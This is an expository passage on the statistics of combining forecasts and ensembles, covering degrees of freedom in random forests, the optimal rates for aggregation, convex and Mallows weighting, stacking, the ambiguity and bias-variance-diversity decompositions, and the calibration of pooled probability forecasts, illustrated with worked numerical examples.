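Random forests add another source of randomness by letting each split use only a random subset of the inputs. Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, estimated degrees of freedom in four simulated settings, with 500 trials per estimate. At every permitted tree size, forests had fewer degrees of freedom when fewer inputs were available at each split. Bagging, which makes all inputs available, always had more degrees of freedom than a standard random forest.

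Fewer degrees of freedom did not always mean better forecasts. In further simulations, Mentch and Zhou found that random forests had the largest advantage over bagging when the data were noisy, but bagging did better when the signal was strong enough. The extra randomness in random forests limits how closely they fit the data, which helps when the data are noisy but hurts when there is little noise.

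Degrees of freedom also don't explain why a forest predicts better than one of its trees. In *Why do Random Forests Work?*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) simulated 500 training observations with five inputs and found that larger forests predicted better but had the same degrees of freedom. This result must hold for equal weights on trees built in the same way, because covariance is additive.

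They propose a measure that does change when trees are averaged, the effective number of parameters. A tree predicts by averaging the training outcomes in one of its leaves, so a forest's prediction is also a weighted average of training outcomes. The measure is $n$ times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the points being predicted. A prediction that copies one outcome contributes $n$ to this average, and a plain average of $k$ outcomes contributes $n/k$. If two fully grown trees copy different outcomes at a new point, the average of their predictions therefore contributes $n/2$.

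If the three regressions are nested, their combination keeps two directions of the data in full, three at half strength and six at one-fifth. Its degrees of freedom are the sum of these strengths, $2+3\times0.5+6\times0.2=4.7$. Its effective number of parameters at the training points is the sum of their squares, $2+3\times0.25+6\times0.04=2.99$, so the fitted values have the same average variance as those of a regression with about three parameters.

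In simulations by Curth and colleagues, as the forest grew, the effective number of parameters at new points fell, and the error there fell or stayed level. They also note that forests can represent functions that no single tree can, so the class of functions becomes richer while the predictions become smoother. Making tree construction more random always smoothed the predictions, but beyond some point it increased the error, so a lower effective number of parameters does not guarantee a lower error.

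Negative correlation learning trains the members of a combination together and rewards them for disagreeing. Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, show that encouraging diversity in this way increases the capacity of the combination, whereas regularisation would reduce it.

### Whether leaving out the parameters hides a cost

Adding nine free weights does not increase Rademacher complexity, so a sceptic can object that this measure conceals an obvious increase in the model's complexity. The measure does leave out some drawbacks of the added parameters. An average of ten one-split trees on ten different inputs can need 1,024 leaves when drawn as a single tree, so it is much harder to interpret. Elder (2004), in *Transcript of Presentation*, also acknowledges that ensembles are hard to reconcile with the principle of minimum description length,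 which favours models that allow a short description of the data.

Parameter counts predict overfitting poorly. They can be too low because they leave out the search that produced the model. Elder gives the example of a winning entry in a 2001 data-mining competition, whose three variables were chosen from 140,000 candidates using only 2,000 cases. Counts can also be far too high, as when they include the thousands of leaves in a large forest.

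*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) shows that parameter counts can mislead even in careful experiments. An influential study by Belkin and co-authors found that test error fell, rose and then fell again as the number of parameters grew. Its experiment with trees first added parameters by adding leaves to one tree and then, once that tree could grow no further, by averaging more trees. Curth and colleagues varied the two separately. With the number of trees fixed, adding leaves lowered the error and in some cases later raised it again, whereas adding trees only lowered it. They could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees at a different point.

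The form of the final model can be misleading in the same way. Buschjäger and Morik found that a forest built to approximate the decision boundary of an overfitted tree did not overfit, but a tree built to approximate a good forest did.

The reply succeeds against parameter counts, but fitted weights still add complexity. Under squared error at the original inputs, the average gap is exactly proportional to the degrees of freedom for a given sample size and noise variance, and weights add degrees of freedom whenever they respond to the data. With ten fixed forecasts, convex weights add at most nine degrees of freedom, and fewer when some weights are zero. At 50 observations and a noise variance of 1, nine degrees of freedom produce an average gap of 0.36. The equality of Rademacher complexities does not show how much fitting the weights adds to the average gap, because it compares only worst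 cases.

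## What it costs to learn the weights from data

A forecaster who fits weights to a limited sample will not find the best weights exactly, and the combined forecast loses some accuracy as a result. The excess risk is the amount by which its expected risk exceeds the oracle's. For a fitted predictor $\hat f$ and a target set $\mathcal C$, such as the list of candidates or their convex hull,

$$\mathbb E\,R(\hat f)=\min_{f\in\mathcal C}R(f)+\text{excess risk}.$$

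A larger target set can only improve the oracle, but it usually raises the excess risk. In the earlier example, where one forecast is always wrong by 1 and the other by 3, the best weights are 0.9 and 0.1, with a risk of 0.90. The fitted weights had an average risk of 0.96, so their excess risk was 0.06.

### Three targets and their rates

In 2000 Arkadi Nemirovski divided aggregation into three problems: matching the best candidate, the best convex combination and the best linear combination, which allows any weights. The optimal rate for each problem is the smallest excess risk, up to a constant factor, that some method can guarantee for every source of data, given limits on the noise and the predictions. Alexandre Tsybakov derived the rates for squared error and random inputs in 2003, and Bunea, Tsybakov and Wegkamp extended them to fixed inputs in *Aggregation for Gaussian Regression*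 (2007). The table ignores the constants and uses $n=10{,}000$.

| Target | Optimal rate | M = 10 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate | $\log M/n$ | 0.00023 | 0.00069 |
| Best convex combination | $M/n$ if $M\le\sqrt n$, otherwise $\sqrt{\log(eM/\sqrt n)/n}$ | 0.0010 | 0.018 |
| Best linear combination | $M/n$ | 0.0010 | 0.10 |

With ten candidates, restricting the weights to be convex does not improve the rate, and learning to match the best combination adds about four times as much error as learning to match the best candidate. With 1,000 candidates, the restriction reduces the added error from 0.10 to 0.018, which is still 26 times the added error for matching the best candidate. The constants may differ between rows, so small differences in the table mean little.

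For a shorter record of 100 observations and ten candidates, the rates are 0.02 for the best candidate and 0.10 for either kind of combination. If we again ignore constants, the best combination is the better target only when it improves on the best candidate by more than about 0.08.

The linear rate follows from the degrees of freedom. Least squares on $M$ fixed, linearly independent forecasts has $M$ degrees of freedom, so the average gap at the original inputs is $2\sigma^2M/n$. Half of this gap arises because the training error is too low, and the other half, $\sigma^2M/n$, is excess risk.

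Bunea and her co-authors conclude that none of the three targets is always best, because learning the weights adds more error for a target with a better oracle. They propose a method that comes close to all three rates at once. It allows any weights but adds a penalty that grows with the number of non-zero weights. Its error is bounded by $1+a$ times the oracle's squared distance from the true regression function, plus a remainder. The forecaster chooses $a>0$, and the remainder grows as $a$ approaches zero.

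Minimising that penalised error exactly means comparing all subsets of the candidates, of which there are 1,024 for ten candidates and about $10^{301}$ for 1,000. Bunea and colleagues also analyse a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which makes the minimisation much easier. The guarantee for this penalty has an extra logarithmic factor and weakens when the candidates are nearly redundant, as forecasts of the same quantity often are.

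### Why equal complexities do not mean equal costs

A list of candidates and its convex hull have the same Rademacher complexity but different optimal rates. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson point out in *Local Rademacher Complexities* (2005) that bounds based on the complexity of the whole class cannot shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Local Rademacher complexity is computed over only the predictors close to the best one, and a method that minimises training error will probably choose one of these.

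Suppose the models are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the best predictor is (1, 0). We count only predictors whose mean squared difference from (1, 0) is at most $r$.

| Distance allowed, r | Two models | Their convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.025 |

At $r=1$, both models are included and the complexities are equal. At smaller distances, the list contains only the best model, while the hull still contains many combinations close to it.

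With $M$ candidates, the local complexity of the hull is at most about $\sqrt{rM/n}$. Under squared error, a combination at distance $r$ from the best one has a risk at least $r$ higher, so it can have the lowest training error only if chance variation in the sample offsets the difference. The local complexity measures how large that variation can be at distance $r$. This bound equals $r$ when $r=M/n$, and at larger distances the variation is too small to offset the difference, which explains the $M/n$ rate for few candidates.

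The local complexity also cannot exceed the complexity of the whole hull, which equals that of the list and grows only like $\sqrt{\log M/n}$. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 observations, this is smaller than $M/n$, so it limits the excess risk. Learning the weights therefore still adds excess risk, but the equal complexity of the hull and the list keeps that risk from growing in proportion to the number of candidates. This limit does not apply to unrestricted weights, because their complexity is infinite.

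Bartlett and colleagues use this balance to derive a bound for finite samples. One version multiplies the balancing distance by a constant of at least 704, and a refinement reduces the constant to 6. The larger constant would make the bound useless for most short records.

### Why selecting one model can cost more

Two models with very different predictions can have almost the same risk, and a small sample may not show which is better. Choosing from a list can therefore be harder than we would expect from its local complexity, which is low because few other candidates lie close to the best one.

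Suppose the bread shop sells 14 loaves with probability 0.55 and 10 loaves otherwise. A model that always forecasts 14 has a risk of 7.2, and one that always forecasts 10 has a risk of 8.8. After 100 days, selection picks the worse model with probability 0.16, so its excess risk over the better model is 0.25. A convex combination with fitted weights forecasts the average of past sales, and its excess risk over the best combination is 0.04.

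| Days of data | Probability of selling 14 | Excess risk of selection | Excess risk of fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.505 | 0.025 | 0.0004 |

In the second row, the models are closer in risk, so choosing between them remains hard even with more data. With 100 times as many observations, the excess risk falls by a factor of 10 for selection and 100 for the fitted weights. The best possible combination also has a lower risk here than the better model. After 100 days, the fitted combination has an average risk of 4.00, compared with 7.2 for the better model.

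Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1998), in *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss*, compared how much data a method needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best member of a class when it must choose a member of that class. The requirement grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ for non-convex classes and like $(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for convex classes of finite pseudo-dimension. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, these are 10,000 and about 460 observations, ignoring constants.

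Lee, Bartlett and Williamson's proof for non-convex classes contained an error. They explain in *Correction to "The Importance of Convexity in Learning With Squared Loss"* (2008) that the result still holds for finite-dimensional classes. A finite list of forecasting models is such a class, so the error does not affect the comparison here.

Mendelson (2008), in *Lower Bounds for the Empirical Minimization Algorithm*, traces the slow rate to the shape of the class rather than its size. Some outcomes lie equally close to two different members of a non-convex class, as 12 lies midway between forecasts of 10 and 14. When outcomes are slightly nearer to one member, the better one is hard to identify, and the hardest case changes with the sample size. For any fixed case, the excess risk eventually falls faster than the slow rate. If the shop's probability stayed at 0.55, 10,000 days of data would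 almost certainly be enough to identify the better model.

More candidates make selection harder. In *Learning by mirror averaging*, Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008) study a problem in which a forecaster must use $n$ observations to identify which of $M$ noisy measurements has a slightly higher mean than the others. If the difference in means is about $\sqrt{\log M/n}$ times the noise level, the largest chance fluctuation among the other measurements can hide the difference. They prove that every rule for selecting a single candidate has an excess risk of at least order $\sqrt{\log M/n}$ in some cases.

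With ten candidates and 10,000 observations, $\sqrt{\log M/n}$ is 0.015, about 66 times the optimal rate for matching the best candidate. A better selection rule cannot remove this gap. *Optimal exponential bounds for aggregation of density estimators* (2014) proves the same lower bound for estimating probability densities, and shows that choosing the candidate with the lowest training error is optimal among rules that select one candidate.

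A forecaster can match the best candidate at the faster rate by mixing candidates. The method that Juditsky and his co-authors propose starts with equal weights and updates them after each observation. The weight of candidate $j$ after $i$ observations is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac1\beta\sum_{t=1}^{i}\ell\big(f_j(x_t),y_t\big)\Big),$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly the weights respond to losses. The final weights are the average of the weights in use before each of the $n$ observations. In the shop, a suitable $\beta$ is 32. If the shop has sold 14 loaves on one more day than it has sold 10, the current weights are 0.62 and 0.38, whereas selection would already put everything on the first model.

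Juditsky and colleagues show that the excess risk relative to the best candidate is at most $\beta\log M/n$ if $\beta$ is large enough. For squared error with predictions and outcomes between −1 and 1, $\beta=8$ is large enough. With ten candidates and 100 observations, the bound is 0.18, whereas the earlier Rademacher argument gives 0.86 for selection. Squared error can be as high as 4 here, so 0.18 is a useful guarantee even for a short record. However, the guarantee is only relative to the best single model, which may be much worse than the best combination.

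This method is not empirical risk minimisation. *Deep learning* (2021) notes that reaching the fast rate for a non-convex benchmark generally requires something more complicated than empirical risk minimisation. For a convex class, minimising training error is enough. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) explains that the excess risk can then fall like $1/n$ even when no member of the class is correct.

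The advantage depends on the loss function. *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation* gives a rate of $\log M/n$ for matching the best candidate under squared error, but $\sqrt{\log M/n}$ under absolute error, a rate that selection already achieves. In the shop, the absolute error of a forecast between 10 and 14 is the weighted average of the two models' errors. Unless the models are tied, training error is therefore lowest when all the weight is on one model, so fitting convex weights is the same as selecting.

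### Why simple fitting is enough for convex weights

For squared error, a forecaster can match the best convex combination at the optimal rate by choosing the convex weights with the lowest training error. Earlier methods that reached this rate had to combine a number of functions that grew exponentially with $M$, so nobody could use them in practice. Lecué (2013), in *Empirical risk minimization is optimal for the convex aggregation problem*, proved that the simple method also reaches it. If outcomes and predictions lie between $-b$ and $b$, then with probability at least $1-4e^{-x}$

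$$R(\hat f)\le\min_{f\in\operatorname{conv}\mathcal F}R(f)+c\,b^2\max\Big(\psi_n(M),\frac xn\Big),$$

where $\psi_n(M)$ is the convex rate and $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the problem.

The proof starts from convexity. Let $f^*$ be the best combination and $f$ any other. The whole segment between them lies in the hull, so moving from $f^*$ towards $f$ cannot lower the risk. For squared error, this implies

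$$R(f)-R(f^*)\ge\mathbb E\big(f(X)-f^*(X)\big)^2 .$$

When the shop sells 14 loaves with probability 0.55, the best combination forecasts 12.2 and has a risk of 3.96. A forecast of 11.2, which is 1 lower, has a risk of 4.96. A combination can therefore have close to the lowest risk only if its predictions are close to those of the best combination. This rules out the near-ties that make selection difficult.

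The squared difference between the losses of $f$ and $f^*$ on a single observation then averages at most $16b^2$ times the difference in their risks, which is the Bernstein condition. If $f$ is only slightly worse than $f^*$, the difference between their losses varies little across observations, so $f$ is unlikely to look much better than $f^*$ by chance. With at most $\sqrt n$ candidates, this condition and the local complexity give the rate $M/n$.

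For more candidates, Lecué uses Bernard Maurey's sampling argument, which shows that a simple average of a few candidates can come close to any convex combination, however many candidates there are. As in the proof of the DeepBoost bound, the average is over $m$ random draws in which each candidate's probability equals its weight in the combination.

Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on forecasts of 102 and 112 give a combined forecast of 106. Drawing one of the two forecasts at random, with the weights as probabilities, gives the same mean and a variance of 24. The average of 24 independent draws has a variance of 1, so its expected squared error is only 1 higher than that of the combination. At least one possible set of 24 draws has a squared error no higher than this expected value. If all predictions lie between −1 and 1, the increase with $m$ draws is at most $1/m$, regardless of the number of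 models $M$.

A larger $m$ gives a closer approximation but more possible averages. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 observations, Lecué's choice is $m=56$. The approximation then adds at most 0.018 to the risk, and the logarithm of the number of averages is at most about 256. The proof uses the line segments that join the best average to each of the others. A segment is convex, so the Bernstein condition holds on it, and the error is of order $256/10{,}000=0.026$. If the proof treated each average as a separate model, the error would be of order $\sqrt{256/10{,}000}=0.16$.

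Lecué uses the sampling argument twice, once to show that some average of 56 candidates is nearly as good as the best combination, and once to replace the forecaster's fitted combination with a random average whose training error is only slightly higher. The result for segments then limits how much worse than the oracle the fitted combination can be.

The improvement over earlier bounds for the same method is small, lowering the rate from 0.026 to 0.018 in this example. The theorem is more useful for showing that forecasters do not need a complicated procedure to fit convex weights. Lecué does not prove a numerical value for $c$, so the theorem shows how the added error from learning the weights depends on $M$ and $n$ but gives no guarantee for a particular record.

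The convex rate is also better than the selection rate, even when the aim is only to match the best single model. With ten candidates and 100 observations, the convex rate is 0.10 and the selection rate is 0.15. With 10,000 observations, they are 0.001 and 0.015. This is a stronger argument for combining than the equality of Rademacher complexities, but it applies to the hardest cases, not to those where one model is clearly best.

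### Fitting the candidates on the same data

These rates assume that the candidates are fixed before the forecaster fits the weights. Splitting the sample is one way to ensure this, but it hurts accuracy when the record is short. With 100 observations and ten candidates, using half the data for the weights raises $M/n$ from 0.1 to 0.2, and the candidates are less accurate because they are fitted to only the other half.

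Splitting the data is unnecessary for a broad group of models. Peng (2026), in *Optimal rates for aggregation of affine estimators*, studies candidates whose fitted values are a fixed linear function of the outcomes plus a constant. These include least-squares regressions and ridge regressions with a penalty set in advance. Peng proves that the optimal rate for convex weights depends on $M$ and $n$ in the same way as with fixed candidates, even though the forecaster uses all the data both to fit the models and to learn the weights.

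Minimising training error alone would not work, since it puts all the weight on the largest of several nested regressions. Peng shows that Mallows averaging attains the optimal rate. It chooses the convex weights that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(y_i-\sum_j w_j\hat f_j(x_i)\Big)^2+2\sigma^2\sum_j w_jk_j ,$$

where $k_j$ is the number of degrees of freedom of candidate $j$ and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. For the earlier regressions with 2, 5 and 11 parameters and a noise variance of 1, the penalty is 22 for the largest model alone and 9.4 for weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The largest model must therefore reduce the sum of squared errors by more than 12.6 to be preferred to that combination.

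Earlier theory showed that Mallows averaging is optimal in the limit of large samples, but its finite-sample bounds were weaker. For general least-squares regressions, Peng's previous bound grew like the smaller of $M^2/n$ and $\sqrt{M/n}$. With ten candidates and 10,000 observations, this is 0.01, ten times the new rate. The new proof again uses segments and Maurey's argument for large $M$. For small $M$, it uses the fact that the Mallows criterion rises quadratically as the fitted values move away from its minimum.

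The benchmark, or oracle, is the best weighting of the fitted candidates, so $M/n$ measures only the extra risk from choosing the weights. The oracle's risk already includes errors in the candidates' parameters. The theorem concerns accuracy at the original inputs and assumes independent noise with known variance and no heavy tails. For large $M$, it also requires bounds on the size of the true means and of the candidates' constants.

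The theorem excludes many forecasting models because it requires fitted values that are a fixed linear function of the outcomes. A regression tree fails this requirement because it uses the outcomes to choose its splits, and an autoregression fails it because it uses past outcomes as inputs. Peng does not expect a universal rate in $n$ and $M$ for nonlinear candidates without further conditions, and suggests sample splitting when nothing else controls their dependence on the data. If the weights are unrestricted, even linear candidates need an extra condition to keep their combinations from depending too heavily on a single direction in the data.

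### Learned stacking

Stacking trains a further model to combine the candidates' predictions, using either one set of weights for all forecasts or weights that vary between products and dates. *Theoretical Guarantees of Learning Ensembling Strategies with Applications to Time Series Forecasting* (Hasson, Maddix and colleagues, 2023) studies training several stacking methods and keeping the one with the lowest error on separate validation data. It proves that the selected method's expected loss is at most $1+2\delta$ times that of the best method trained, plus a remainder. Choosing a smaller $\delta$ may increase the remainder.

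This guarantee is weaker than the bounds on excess risk. If the best method has an expected loss of 100 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the bound allows a loss of 110 however small the remainder is. The benchmark is also the best stacking method after training, not the best possible weights, so if all the methods estimate their weights badly, the selected method can satisfy the guarantee and still forecast badly.

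The theorem covers methods that learn their weights, whereas an earlier result by van der Laan and co-authors directly covered only fixed combinations. The new theorem assumes independent observations, and Hasson and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply directly to time series. Their evidence for forecasting is an experiment with six models on five datasets. The weights could vary between series, forecast dates and quantiles, and penalties pushed them towards being equal across each. The researchers fitted the weights on one stretch of data and chose the strength of the penalties on a later one. The table gives the average quantile loss on test data, where lower is better.

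| Dataset | One model, chosen on validation data | Equal weights | Learned weights, no penalty | Learned weights, chosen penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.0560 | 0.0616 | 0.0475 | 0.0494 |
| Kaggle | 0.1201 | 0.1556 | 0.1979 | 0.1663 |
| M4 daily | 0.0332 | 0.0431 | 0.0280 | 0.0266 |
| Traffic | 0.0987 | 0.1458 | 0.0986 | 0.0940 |
| Wiki | 0.3339 | 0.3866 | 0.3366 | 0.3187 |

Learned weights with chosen penalties beat both equal weights and the selected model on four of the five datasets, although equal weights often do better in other studies. On the fifth, the Kaggle data, the learned weights had a loss 38 per cent higher than that of the selected model and 7 per cent higher than that of equal weights, possibly because the best weights changed between the fitting and test periods. Such a change cannot happen under the theorem's assumption that all observations come from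 the same distribution.

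## Why an average of forecasts has a smaller error than its members do on average

Averaging can reduce forecast error even without estimated weights. If the loss function is convex, a combination with convex weights is at least as accurate as its members are on average. This result does not depend on complexity theory or on the length of the record.

### Jensen's inequality

A loss function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Squared error and absolute error are both convex. For such a loss and any convex weights, Jensen's inequality gives

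$$\ell\Big(\sum_j w_jf_j,\;y\Big)\le\sum_j w_j\,\ell(f_j,y).$$

With two forecasts, the left side is the height of the graph at a point between them and the right side is the height of the line above that point. Adding forecasts one at a time extends the result to any number of them.

Suppose the outcome is 10 and two models forecast 8 and 14. Their absolute errors are 2 and 4, which average 3, but the average forecast is 11 and is wrong by only 1. The errors partly cancel because they have opposite signs. If the models forecast 12 and 14, their errors are again 2 and 4, but they have the same sign, so the average forecast of 13 is wrong by 3, the same as the models' average error.

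The inequality holds for every outcome, so it also holds for the average loss over any set of dates and for the risk. It doesn't require independent observations or a stable environment. The right side is the expected loss of a forecaster who picks one model at random, with the weights as probabilities. Averaging is therefore at least as good as a random pick is on average, which is a much weaker claim than beating the best model.

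### The size of the gain under squared error

For squared error, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, gave an exact formula for the gain, now known as the ambiguity decomposition. Write $e_j=f_j-y$ for the error of model $j$. Because the weights sum to one, the combined error is $e=\sum_jw_je_j$. The weighted variance of the errors around this mean is

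$$\sum_jw_j(e_j-e)^2=\sum_jw_je_j^2-e^2 .$$

The outcome cancels from $e_j-e$, which equals $f_j-f_w$. Rearranging gives

$$(f_w-y)^2=\sum_jw_j(f_j-y)^2-\sum_jw_j(f_j-f_w)^2 .$$

The squared error of the combination is the average squared error of the members minus the spread of their forecasts.

| Forecasts (outcome 10) | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
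| 8 and 14 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 12 and 14 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Under squared error, averaging helps a little even in the second row, where both models forecast too high, because squaring gives the larger error disproportionate weight. The formula also holds when some weights are negative, as long as they sum to one, but the spread can then be negative, so the combined forecast is no longer guaranteed to have an error at or below the weighted average of its members' errors.

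A forecaster can calculate the spread before the outcome is known. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the spread is also a lower bound on the members' average squared error. A large spread is therefore not necessarily good news. If two models forecast 8 and 14, their average squared error is at least 9, whatever the outcome.

The average forecast has a lower risk than the best member only when the spread exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk. In the bread shop, the two models have an average risk of 6 and a spread of 1, so their equally weighted average has a risk of 5, which is still higher than model A's. For two unbiased forecasts with independent errors, the equally weighted average has a lower risk than the better forecast only if the other forecast's error variance is less than three times as large.

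Unequal weights can give a smaller error than equal ones. Krogh and Vedelsby show that at the best convex weights, a model's risk minus its mean squared distance from the combination is the same for every model with a positive weight. In the earlier example of independent errors of size 1 and 3, the best weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The two differences are $1-0.1$ and $9-8.1$, both equal to the combination's risk of 0.9. A poor model can therefore improve the combination if its forecasts differ enough from those of the other models.

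Making the members disagree more usually also raises their average error. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five neural networks on 200 points from a square wave and held back a different group of points from each network so that the networks would differ more. Averaged over 12 runs, the combination had the same error when each network trained without 40 of the points as when all five used all the data. In other set-ups, holding back data sometimes lowered the combination's error and sometimes raised it.

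### Correlation limits the gain

Suppose the errors of $M$ forecasts have mean zero, the same variance $\sigma^2$ and the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair. The variance of their equal-weighted average consists of $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, all divided by $M^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\Big).$$

| Number of forecasts | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
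|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 82% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% | 80.2% |
| No limit | 0% | 50% | 80% |

The table gives the variance that remains after averaging, as a share of a single forecast's variance. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten forecasts leaves 82 per cent, and adding more can't reduce it below 80 per cent. Whatever the correlation, averaging two forecasts achieves half of the possible reduction and averaging ten achieves 90 per cent of it, so a forecaster gains little from adding many more models of the same kind.

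Models' forecast errors can be highly correlated even when the models make different mistakes, because all forecasts miss the unpredictable part of the outcome by the same amount. If that part has variance 4 and each model adds an independent error with variance 1, the forecast errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging ten models reduces the total variance from 5 to 4.1, which is nine-tenths of the reduction that any method could achieve. If the correlation comes from shared mistakes instead, adding a different kind of model might reduce the variance to less than 80 per cent of a single model's, the floor for averaging models with this correlation.

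### Bias, variance and covariance

The formula for correlated errors assumes unbiased forecasts. Ueda and Nakano extended it in 1996. Imagine fitting every model again on many different samples of past data. A model's bias is its average error over those samples, and its variance measures how much its forecast changes from one sample to the next. For an equal-weighted average, leaving out the noise in the outcome,

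$$\mathbb E(\bar f-y)^2=\overline{\text{bias}}^{\,2}+\frac1M\,\overline{\text{variance}}+\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)\overline{\text{covariance}},$$

where a bar denotes an average over models, or over pairs of models for the covariance. Adding models shrinks the variance term. It does nothing to a bias that all the models share.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the terms so that the first two describe only the individual members. The expected squared error, again without the noise, is the members' average squared bias plus their average variance minus the diversity, which is the expected spread from the ambiguity decomposition. The table applies this to ten models, each with a variance of 5 and a covariance of 4 with every other model.

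| Ten models | Average squared bias | Average variance | Diversity | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All too high by 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Five too high by 2, five too low by 2 | 4 | 5 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

The members have an expected squared error of 9 in both rows, but averaging removes far more of the error when their biases have opposite signs. Wood and colleagues show that models of the same family, which differ only because of random variation in training, have identical biases, so averaging them reduces variance and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging models from different families can reduce both variance and bias.

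Wood and colleagues bagged regression trees of a fixed depth on Californian housing data. The trees' average bias and variance stayed constant as the number of trees grew, so the whole improvement came from diversity. On images of handwritten digits, they compared bags of small neural networks with bags of larger ones. The small networks were more diverse, but the larger networks had lower bias and variance, and their combination was more accurate. Wood and colleagues therefore advise against maximising diversity for its own sake.

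The decomposition also extends to other losses if the forecaster uses the kind of average that suits the loss. For the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, this is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For example, if two models give an event probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97, their rescaled geometric mean is about 0.90.

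| What happens | Average loss of the models | Loss of the ordinary mean, 0.835 | Loss of the geometric mean, 0.897 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event occurs | 0.194 | 0.180 | 0.109 |
| The event does not occur | 2.355 | 1.802 | 2.271 |

The geometric mean gains 0.085 whether or not the event occurs, so its gain depends only on how much the models disagree, as under squared error. The ordinary mean gains 0.013 if the event occurs and 0.553 if it doesn't, so its gain can't be calculated from the models' disagreement alone. Neither mean can do worse than the models do on average.

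### Losses for which averaging can hurt

If the loss is not convex, the average forecast can have a larger loss than its members do on average. Suppose the outcome is 0, two models forecast 0 and 10, and the loss is the absolute error capped at 1. The models' losses are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, but the average forecast of 5 has a loss of 1. A buyer who pays only for forecasts within one unit of the outcome has a loss of this kind, and would do better to pick one of the two models at random than to average them.

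Some common accuracy measures have the same problem. The symmetric percentage error, or sMAPE, divides the absolute error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. If the outcome is 10, forecasts of 10 and 30 have errors of 0 and 100 per cent, which average 50 per cent, but the average forecast of 20 has an error of 67 per cent.

The guarantee also depends on taking a mean. If the outcome is 9 and the forecasts are 0, 0 and 9, the members' absolute errors average 6. The mean forecast also has an error of 6, but the median forecast has an error of 9. A majority vote can also do worse than its members do on average. If three independent classifiers are each right 40 per cent of the time on a question with two answers, their majority is right only 35 per cent of the time. Wood and colleagues prove that when the loss counts wrong answers, the benefit of combining depends on the true answers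 under any combination rule.

### Averages of probability forecasts

A probability forecast is calibrated if events given a probability of 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A linear pool is a weighted average of probability forecasts with convex weights. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that a linear pool of distinct calibrated forecasts is not calibrated unless one forecast has all the weight.

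Suppose an event occurs only when two fair coins both land heads, and each of two forecasters sees a different coin. A forecaster who sees heads gives a probability of 0.5, and one who sees tails gives 0. Both are calibrated. Their average is 0.5 when both coins land heads, although the event is then certain, and 0.25 when only one does, although the event is then impossible. The average is underconfident because a forecaster who sees heads is still uncertain about the coin the other has seen.

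Jensen's inequality still holds in this example. The average squared error is 0.125 for each forecaster and 0.094 for the pool, so a combination can be more accurate than its members even when it is less well calibrated.

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extends the result to forecasts of quantities such as temperature. Calibration can be checked using the probability that a forecast gave to a value at or below the outcome. Over many outcomes, a calibrated forecast's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. The pool's probability is the weighted average of its members' probabilities, so if the members are calibrated but not perfectly correlated, its variance is below 1/12. Outcomes then fall near the middle of the pool's predicted range too often, which means that the cancellation that makes the average a better point forecast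 also makes its predicted range too wide.

The ambiguity decomposition gives the size of the mismatch between a linear pool's variance and the squared error of its mean. Suppose an outcome is the sum of three independent parts, each with mean zero and variance 1. One forecaster knows the first part, another knows the second, and nobody knows the third. Each correctly states a variance of 2. The spread, which is the average squared distance of their forecasts from the mean forecast, has an expected value of 0.5. The expected squared error is therefore 2 for each forecaster but 1.5 for the mean forecast. The variance of a linear pool is the members' average variance plus the spread, so here it is 2.5 on average.

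Wang and colleagues warn that seeking diverse forecasts may improve the point forecast but harm the probability forecast. Pooling can still improve calibration when the members are overconfident, as they often are. If the two forecasters each stated a variance of 1, the pool's variance would be 1.5 on average, which matches its actual error. If the members disagree little, however, a pool of overconfident forecasts can remain overconfident.

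One remedy is to average quantiles instead of probabilities, an approach that Taylor and Meng trace to Lichtendahl and co-authors. If the two forecasts above are normal distributions, averaging their quantiles gives a variance of 2, which is still too high but closer to 1.5.

Another remedy is to recalibrate the pool on past data. In the coin example, a forecaster with enough records would learn to treat a pooled probability of 0.5 as 1 and one of 0.25 as 0. Ranjan and Gneiting's version passes the pooled probability through a curve with two estimated parameters. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) reports that this method corrected the excess width for stock returns and daily temperatures. A forecaster with a short record may not estimate the curve accurately.

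### Evidence from competitions and benchmarks

Combinations have long done well in large forecasting competitions. In the M4 competition of 2018, entrants forecast 100,000 time series. According to *The M4 Competition*, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical models. The winning method mixed statistical and machine-learning features, and its sMAPE was almost 10 per cent lower than the benchmark's, which was also a combination. A combination of seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method came second.

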